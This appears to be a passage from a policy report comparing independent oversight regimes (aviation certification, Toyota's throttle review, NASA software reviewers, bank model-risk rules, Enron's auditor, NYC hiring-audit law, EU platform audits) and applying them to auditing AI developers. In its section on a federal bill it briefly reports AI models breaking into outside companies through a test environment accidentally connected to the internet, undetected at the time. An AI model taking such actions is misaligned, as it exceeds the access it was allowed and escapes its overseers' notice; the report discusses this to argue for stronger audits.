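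The FAA still delegates, and in May 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority for three years. That September, it began alternating weeks with Boeing in issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a newly built aircraft is safe to operate. Over eight months, the FAA (2026) saw comparable production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, so it returned the whole job to Boeing in July 2026. This is evidence that a manufacturer's staff can do routine checks well, at least while the regulator is watching closely. But MCAS was a design problem, and judging whether a design is safe is harder than checking that an aircraft matches an approved design.

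### Toyota's throttle software

During the 2000s, many Toyota drivers reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves. Sticking pedals and floor mats that trapped the accelerator explained some incidents. But Toyota had replaced the cable between the pedal and the engine with an electronic throttle, and critics suspected the electronics. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, asked NASA to investigate.

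NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) examined the throttle in several ways. Engineers searched the source code with automatic tools and used model checking to see whether the software's logic could reach a dangerous state. They also exposed vehicles to electromagnetic interference and worked out which combinations of electrical faults in the pedal circuit might go undetected. Drivers' complaints were a less reliable source because their number partly reflected publicity. Complaints about all manufacturers rose immediately after media coverage of the Toyota investigations.

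NASA was independent of Toyota and had long experience of critical software. According to the Department of Transportation, Michael Kirsch, NASA's principal engineer on the study, said that NASA "found no evidence" that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. The engineers recognised that they could not prove the system incapable of causing one, because nobody can fully analyse or test software that complex. The Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, was less careful, announcing that there was "no electronic-based cause" and adding "Period", according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*.

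Engineers working as experts for plaintiffs in lawsuits over the crashes later reached a different conclusion, after reading Toyota's source code in a secure room under a court's confidentiality order. One of them, Michael Barr, testified in an Oklahoma case in 2013 about a 2005 Camry that had crashed, killing a passenger. He said that a single corrupted bit in the computer's memory could stop the software task that controlled the throttle while the throttle was open, and that the car's backup checks would not reliably catch this. He also said Toyota had told NASA that the memory could correct such errors, when the memory in that Camry could not. If so, NASA's engineers, though independent and competent, had trusted a false statement from the company they were examining.

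The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the parties settled before it could decide on punitive damages. The verdict did not settle the engineering dispute. Barr had shown how the software could fail, but such a failure might leave no trace after the engine restarted, so nobody could prove that it had happened in that crash. Toyota denied that its electronics were to blame. Barr was also working for the plaintiffs, and most other engineers have never been able to check his findings because the code is secret. Kane, Liberman and colleagues (2011) had only public documents to work from when they assessed the government's studies in *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*.

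After NASA's study, NHTSA considered requiring brakes that override the accelerator, which would protect drivers whatever caused the car to accelerate. The hospital's dose ceiling also works whatever the cause. NHTSA also considered requiring recorders that would provide better evidence after a crash.

According to the National Academies, NHTSA's 2011 report combined NASA's findings with the agency's own analysis of complaints, warranty claims and crash investigations. NHTSA could study the accidents itself but needed NASA's expertise to study the software. A better way to settle the remaining dispute would be a third review by engineers whom neither side pays, with access to the code and hardware and the right to publish their reasoning.

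### NASA's independent software reviewers

NASA has a permanent group that does this kind of work on its own spacecraft, the Independent Verification and Validation Program, which opened in Fairmont, West Virginia, in 1993. Verification means checking that software meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification describes what the mission needs.

The programme's origins date to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A leaking seal caused the accident, and software played no part. But the presidential commission that investigated it found that safety offices at two NASA centres reported to the organisations whose work they were supposed to check. The National Research Council later recommended independent checks of the shuttle's software.

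The programme's analysts are independent of the projects they review but not of NASA, since they are its employees and contractors. They answer to the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance at headquarters and are funded from a central safety budget, so a project manager who is over budget can't save money by cutting the review. The engineering standard for this kind of work, IEEE 1012, also calls for technical independence, which means reviewers form their own understanding of the problem and of how the software solves it, rather than simply repeating the developers' tests.

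Analysts can start with the requirements, long before there is a finished program to test, and report problems while they are still easy for the developers to fix. The analysts can't cancel a launch, and the project decides what to do about each finding, though the safety office can take a serious disagreement to senior managers.

It is hard to measure how much the programme helps. The usual method is to count the faults that reviewers find and estimate what each would have cost to fix later. Suppose a $3 million review finds 100 faults that cost $10,000 each to fix now and would have cost $100,000 each just before launch. The review saves $9 million, three times its cost. But if the developers would have found 80 of those faults soon afterwards, when fixing them cost $20,000 each, the saving is

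80 × $10,000 + 20 × $90,000 = $2.6 million

and the review no longer pays for itself. (All these figures are invented.) Nobody knows what the developers would have found, so published estimates of the return deserve caution. They can also miss the main benefit, which is a lower chance of losing a spacecraft or its crew. Comparing missions that had a review with missions that did not would not settle the matter either, because NASA concentrates its reviewers on the most important and difficult missions.

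Reviewers also can't find faults in software that nobody asks them to study. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because a program on the ground produced thruster data in pound-force seconds, while the navigation team's software expected newton-seconds. The accident board listed inadequate verification and validation of the ground software as a contributing cause. An AI vendor could make the same mistake by having experts study its model but not the program that converts patients' weights from pounds.

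### Effective challenge in banks

Banks depend on statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money they could lose in a bad week. In 2011 two US regulators published the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) Its main principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. This requires three things:

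- **Incentives.** The people who check the model should generally not have built it or use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Their pay and performance reviews can reward critical work.
- **Competence.** They need the technical skill to criticise the model, and must also know the business that uses it.
- **Influence.** They need explicit authority to challenge the developers, and a manager senior enough to make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

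The Federal Reserve and OCC allowed developers to do some of the checking if an independent person critically reviewed it. They judged independence by what the reviewers actually did as well as by separate reporting lines. Past changes to models were good evidence of the reviewers' influence. An assessor of an AI vendor could similarly check whether its safety team has ever changed a release, since a team that never has may have little influence, whatever its formal powers.

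The guidance also called for banks to check both a model's reasoning and its results. Reviewers check the reasoning by examining the model's design, assumptions and data, including whether the data represents the bank's actual customers. They later compare the model's forecasts with what happened. Between these two checks, they monitor the model in use, including how often employees override it, because frequent overrides suggest a limitation that should be investigated.

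At the hospital vendor, a reviewer who checked the reasoning would ask whether the training drafts represented the patients, and might find that children were missing before any child received a wrong dose. Checking the results would reveal the habit only after the children's ward started using the assistant. Checking results is still essential, because a sensibly designed assistant can perform badly. The pharmacists' edits would be equivalent to overrides, and a sudden increase in them on one ward could be an early warning.

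The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that bank staff are less likely to question a model when its errors benefit them, which is a weakness of relying on users to complain. For example, a trader has little reason to report that a model understates the risk of the trader's own positions.

The new rules did not prevent a serious failure at JPMorgan within a year. In January 2012 the bank approved a new model for measuring the risk of trades in its London office. According to the bank's own task force, the people running the model copied data between spreadsheets by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. This halved the result and made the trades look less risky. The bank's model reviewers had noticed problems but approved the model under pressure from the trading unit to decide quickly. The bank went on to lose about $6 billion on the trades. The model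 helped to hide the risk, though it did not cause the losses.

In April 2026 regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still calls for effective challenge by people with expertise, sufficient independence and influence, and for separate checks on a model's reasoning and its results. But it gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the bank's organisational structure. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

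The new version excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so each bank must decide for itself how to govern them. A traditional credit model gets more detailed guidance than a chatbot built on a frontier model, even though the chatbot is harder to explain. For the models the new version does cover, the Federal Reserve accepts that reviewers may sometimes find it more practical to use interpretability measures or compare a model with others than to examine the theory behind it.

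Banks that buy models, like the small vendor that builds on a laboratory's API, may not get the code, data or method from the supplier. The guidance still advises banks to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its results.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Few outside auditors have had better access to a client. Andersen's staff had permanent offices at Enron's Houston headquarters. The firm had also done much of Enron's internal audit work and advised on some of the complicated partnerships that it later audited. Enron used these partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts.

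Some people at Andersen understood the danger. In February 2001, senior partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed its aggressive accounting, its dependence on the partnerships, and fees that might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to how Enron accounted for some of its deals. After Enron complained about him, Andersen removed him from work on the company.

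In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. This was a lot of money for the partners in Houston but only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Andersen would therefore have been within the usual limit of 10% or 15% of fees from one client, at least if regulators applied it to the whole firm. AI evaluators may need limits for each team or lead assessor as well as for the whole firm.

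Enron had to correct several years of accounts, and its shareholders lost almost everything. A jury convicted its auditor, Andersen, of obstructing justice after Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents. Andersen had collapsed by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Congress responded to the scandal in 2002 by barring auditors of listed companies from doing their clients' internal audits and several kinds of consulting. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor.

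AI researchers who ask for employee-like access are right that it helps outsiders understand a company. Andersen had something close to it, and the people who used it came to depend on the client. The bank regulators' three conditions help to separate Andersen's failure from the others:

| Who checked | Incentive to object | Competence | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's delegated staff | Weak, since Boeing employed them | Strong | Could warn managers and, with more difficulty, the FAA |
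| FAA engineers | Stronger | Too little information about MCAS | Could withhold approval, but managers sometimes overruled them |
| NASA's engineers on the Toyota study | Strong | Strong, but partly dependent on what Toyota told them | Could advise NHTSA |
| NASA's software reviewers | Strong, with central funding | Strong | Could advise projects and take disputes higher |
| Andersen's Enron team | Weak | Deep knowledge of the company | Could refuse to approve the accounts |

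Andersen's team had the most direct power of anyone in the table but did not use it. Giving AI auditors a veto over releases would similarly achieve little if they were afraid to lose the client.

### More independence for greater harm

Engineers who write safety standards have had to decide how much independence is enough. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, requires an assessment of whether such a system is safe enough, and ties the assessor's independence to the harm that a failure could cause:

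| Possible consequence | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | A person who did not do the work |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | An independent person or a separate department |
| Several deaths | A separate department or a separate organisation |
| Very many deaths | A separate organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the choice depends on how complex and new the design is and on the developers' experience with similar designs. An unfamiliar technology needs the more independent assessor. A similar scale, based on required reliability, applies to the parts of the system that carry out the safety functions.

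The hospital assistant could kill one patient with a wrong dose, so on this scale it would need at least an independent person. A separate department would be more suitable because the technology is new and hard to explain. A frontier model that could kill thousands of people would need a separate organisation, so a panel of the company's own leaders, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, would not qualify.

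Standards for aircraft software use a milder version of the same idea, in which the checker can be a colleague at the same company. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and for 30 of them someone other than the author must do the checking. For software whose failure would have only minor effects, it sets 26 objectives and requires independent checking for 2.

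These scales sensibly reserve scarce independent experts for the cases where the stakes are highest. But they are based mainly on engineering judgment, not on experiments showing that a separate organisation finds more faults than a separate department. They also deal more with reporting lines than with money. A manufacturer can satisfy IEC 61508 with an outside firm that it chooses and pays, which is the arrangement that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat.

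### What carries over to AI

Much of what went wrong in these cases had little to do with the technology. The FAA received only fragments of the information it needed, and JPMorgan's reviewers worked under schedule pressure. Both can happen at an AI vendor. Boeing's extension of MCAS to low speeds resembles the opening of a children's ward. In each case, people relied on assumptions from an earlier use of the system. A rule requiring a new independent review for any major change of use could help prevent this mistake.

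The methods transfer well to the ordinary software around a model. Engineers wrote the hospital's dose ceiling line by line, so a reviewer can compare its code with the specification and check who has permission to turn the ceiling off. Reviewers can inspect the monitors and access controls at a frontier laboratory in the same way.

The hospital vendor's model learned its behavior in training, unlike MCAS and Toyota's software, which engineers wrote. MCAS did roughly what its engineers had specified, and a reviewer could have read the specification and objected to its dependence on one sensor. Barr could point to a particular task in Toyota's program and explain what would happen if it stopped. But nobody at the hospital vendor wrote an instruction to give every patient the adult dose. The training program could be free of errors and still produce a model that did so, and a reviewer could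 know what the engineers intended without knowing what the model had learned.

A vendor can write part of a specification after the model is built, such as "multiply the child's weight by 15 mg, up to the adult maximum". Reviewers can then test the model against it and look inside the model for signs of the calculation. This works for doses because pharmacists agree on the right answer. It is much harder to write down everything a general-purpose assistant should and shouldn't do. Bank models are the closest comparison because they also learn from data, but bank regulators have left generative AI out of their guidance.

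Speed is another difference. A major aircraft certification typically takes about five years. At its current pace, a frontier developer would release about 16 major models in that time. AI companies would have to release models less often, or their reviewers would have to reuse work from earlier models and concentrate on what had changed.

These cases are also a biased sample. A crash or a bankruptcy can lead to a long public inquiry, while a reviewer who prevents one may leave only a note in a company's files. JATR points out that the world had averaged only one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and most aviation authorities delegate some of their work to industry. The 737 MAX therefore shows how delegation can fail, but not how often it does. AI vendors could start collecting better evidence by recording every serious fault that independent reviewers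 find, whether the company's own tests had missed it, and what the company changed as a result.

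## Audits required by law or promised to governments

Some governments now require outside audits of certain AI systems, and six large companies have promised the White House to hire external auditors. New York City's law, the best studied, took effect in 2023, so researchers have had time to examine what companies do when they must pay for an audit.

### Bias audits in New York City

Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen people for jobs and promotions. An independent auditor must check the software for race and sex bias every year. The employer must post a summary of the results online and tell applicants that it uses the software.

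The auditor mainly compares how often different groups pass. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get through, the "impact ratio" for women is

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

American regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 makes employers publish the ratio but doesn't forbid a low one.

An auditor can calculate this ratio without knowing why the software rejects anyone. Most employers lease the software from a vendor, and *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that neither they nor their auditors typically have direct access to the vendor's system or training data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover only the software or the whole hiring process around it.

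Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if the software replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, for example by producing a score that counts for more than any other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets this condition, so two companies could use the same product and only one would need an audit. A hospital under a similar law might say that its drafting assistant needs no audit because its nurses make the final decision about every dose.

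Employers also have a financial reason not to publish a bad audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published low ratio would help the person suing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer that hides a bad audit has a 5% chance of paying the maximum fine for a year, while publishing it adds a 5% chance of losing a $2 million lawsuit. Hiding the audit would then cost about $27,000 on average, while publishing it would cost an average of $100,000.

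Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, though more than 98% of those companies track applicants with software, which often includes automated tools. Some auditors used test data instead of real applicants' records. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit at the same web address, which made it hard to see whether their results had changed.

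Missing data could also hide discrimination. Suppose 200 of 400 men pass and 180 of 400 women pass, which gives a ratio of 0.9, but another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If 100 of them were women, of whom 10 passed, and 100 were men, of whom 50 passed, the true rates would be 38% for women and 50% for men. That ratio is 0.76, below the four-fifths line. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often move a ratio below the line in the real audits. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the analysis.

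The city's enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by New York State's comptroller. City officials had identified one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to its hotline never reached the right department. The city has agreed to make most of the changes the comptroller recommended.

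In Gujarat, engineers re-checked the auditors' measurements, and the regulator punished the worst polluters. New York City did much less checking and punishing, which may explain why so few employers took the law seriously. The city was also unlikely to learn about software faults from complaints, because rejected applicants seldom know how a program scored them.

### Audits of large platforms in Europe

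The European Union's Digital Services Act gives auditors a broader job and better access. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users must have an independent audit every year. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), this requirement began in 2024. The auditors check whether the company complies with the act, including its requirement to assess and reduce the risks its service creates for society.

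The platform chooses and pays its auditor. But the auditor can't have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous year, and the fee can't depend on the result. The platform must answer the auditor's questions and provide access to relevant data and premises. Auditors can also test algorithms, such as those that choose which videos a user sees next.

Companies published the first reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work, with EY auditing Google and Meta, and KPMG auditing TikTok. Wikipedia used a specialist firm, Holistic AI. Accounting firms have long experience checking whether a company follows a procedure. It is harder to judge whether a platform has reduced a risk to teenagers enough, because the act sets no numerical threshold.

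Auditors give a separate opinion on each duty and must explain any case in which they could not reach one. Some declined to give an opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. This avoided conflict with an official inquiry but left readers without an independent view of some of the most disputed questions. If a platform passed on 45 duties and the auditor gave no opinion on another 5, the platform could say that every opinion was favourable, and readers would need to look at the 5 omissions to judge how reassuring that was.

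### Testing, paperwork or understanding

Laws on frontier AI vary in how much they require from outsiders:

| Rule | Status | Must outsiders examine the company or model? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act | Usually, by testing the model | Testing, with written reasons for accepting the remaining risk |
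| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Published paperwork and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | Published paperwork and incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Yes, every year | Published paperwork and a check of the company's compliance |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a company to understand its model. Like OpenAI's governance framework, it requires the developer to explain why it accepts the remaining risk and when that reasoning would no longer hold. But the developer's own staff write the explanation, and outside evaluators mainly test the model. The developer can also skip outside evaluation if it fails to find qualified evaluators, or if the model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already gone through the full process.

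The code also calls for someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board that the company's risk management works. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lacked this role.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach. The state trusts frontier companies to design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

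New York's law is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Fast reports would help investigators find fresh evidence, but only if the company notices the incident. Anthropic, for example, took two months to detect and report the false police tip.

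Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that the law sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised on the wording of this one, says the auditors' job is to verify that a company follows its safety procedures and the law. A company with weak procedures could therefore pass by following them. Auditors would need to do more than this to explain why a model behaves as it does.

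Other states are deciding who may do the audits. California has passed a law to create a register of AI auditors and ban anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Under a companion law, officials are to work out standards with outside groups. Virginia legislators have ordered a study of how the state could license auditors. A register makes it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but a broad ban could also exclude useful critics. Gender Shades audited face-analysis products without an invitation, and California will have to decide whether people who do such work need to register.

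None of these frontier laws would cover the hospital vendor, which doesn't train frontier models, but laws on medical devices might. In the European Union, an outside body has to assess many kinds of medical software before a vendor can sell them. American law exempts some software that advises doctors, but only if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. A draft that reads "180 mg, because 12 kg × 15 mg per kg" might appear to meet this condition, which is about understanding, but the explanation could be wrong about how the model reached the dose. A vendor that had examined the model's internals could say whether the explanation was accurate.

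### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act began as a proposal to license private auditors, known as independent verification organisations. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argued for the proposal after the Hugging Face attack. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes this approach. They pointed out that the public knew about the attack because companies had disclosed it. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. The break-ins happened when a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and nobody detected them at the time.

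Freedman and Hadfield would have auditors judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, which is harder than judging whether the company follows it. They expect that a legal requirement would create a profession of auditors outside the laboratories and give insurers a basis for pricing the risk. They compare this to aviation, where Boeing would not be the only one to decide whether an aircraft with a structural problem could fly. But in the case of the 737 MAX, the FAA had the power to refuse approval and didn't know enough about MCAS to use it well.

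OpenAI supported parts of the bill in September, including the independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement of this kind. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so the endorsement is weak evidence of OpenAI's view of the current version.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the revised bill with two other proposals. None of them is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in other ways:

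- **The revised FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to outsiders. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

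The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards taking the choice of examiner away from the vendor. A government evaluator doesn't depend on the company for its next contract and could spend long enough inside the company to learn how it works. But the government would have to recruit from the same few hundred specialists as everyone else, and the FAA's experience with Boeing shows the risk of having too few people oversee a large company.

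### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House listed as SpaceX in December. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team should check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers.

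If the companies do this, they will have something close to the internal audit function that Schuett could not find at any frontier developer in 2024. The external auditor's job would be narrower than explaining the model. At the hospital vendor, for example, the auditor would check that the dose ceiling is on and blocks overdoses, but would not necessarily ask why the assistant keeps writing them.

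The accord gave no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the government's AI task force, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports:

| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether an existing safety team is enough |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's access, and when the audit must finish |
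| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the minimum must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance | What happens if it doesn't meet |

The first row matters because the December wording is looser than the accord's. A safety team that reports to management could "monitor model safety", but it could not independently check its own controls. The dates are also in an awkward order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The auditor could use that month to criticise the draft standards, if the contract allows it.

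Stan notes that the commitments remain voluntary. OpenAI might cite the embedded assessments it announced in November, but these examine selected safety claims and don't cover all its controls.

### Who counts as an auditor

The accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises these omissions and warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Suppose one company gives six specialists four months with its models, records and staff, and another pays the firm that designed its controls to spend two weeks reading the manual. Both could say they had hired an external auditor.

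Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance. Stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring it customers and keep out some competitors. But the accord's two pages do leave these matters out, as any reader can check, and Arthur Andersen's work for Enron shows why they are important.

Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start, use defined criteria, and have their own work independently reviewed. Reports should name the safeguards the auditors examined and those they left out. Desai also thinks a good audit needs both people who understand how models behave and people who know how to check a company's controls, since someone with one skill may lack the other. Accreditation would help a buyer confirm that an auditor has a sound process. It would be weaker evidence that the auditor could find a fault like the fixed-dose habit, so an accrediting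 body could also give auditors models with planted faults and see how many they find.

### Starting with voluntary terms

The accord may bring in auditors sooner than a law would. The companies signed it in September and promised to hire auditors by the end of December, while the audits required by the law Illinois passed in July don't start until 2028. The companies also have their own reason to take part. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the signing that the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

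Detailed rules can also do harm if legislators write them too early. New York City's Local Law 144 specified one ratio, and auditors calculated it even when missing data made it unreliable. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too soon can lock in policies that don't work, while waiting can leave society unprotected. They propose using the law to collect evidence first. A legal requirement is stronger than a voluntary promise because a company can't simply stop reporting. Some contributors to their report have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI, but Local Law 144 supports their concern about acting too soon.

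Little happens to a company that breaks a voluntary promise. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms in much the same way. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might get into trouble with its investors or consumer-protection officials, but one that hired a lenient auditor probably would not.

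The accord says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Legislators would then need to know what the voluntary audits cost, what access the auditors had, which faults they found and what the companies changed. Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to a committee of the board, which may keep them private. If the six companies publish only their auditors' names, Illinois will have learned very little from the voluntary audits by the time its own begin.
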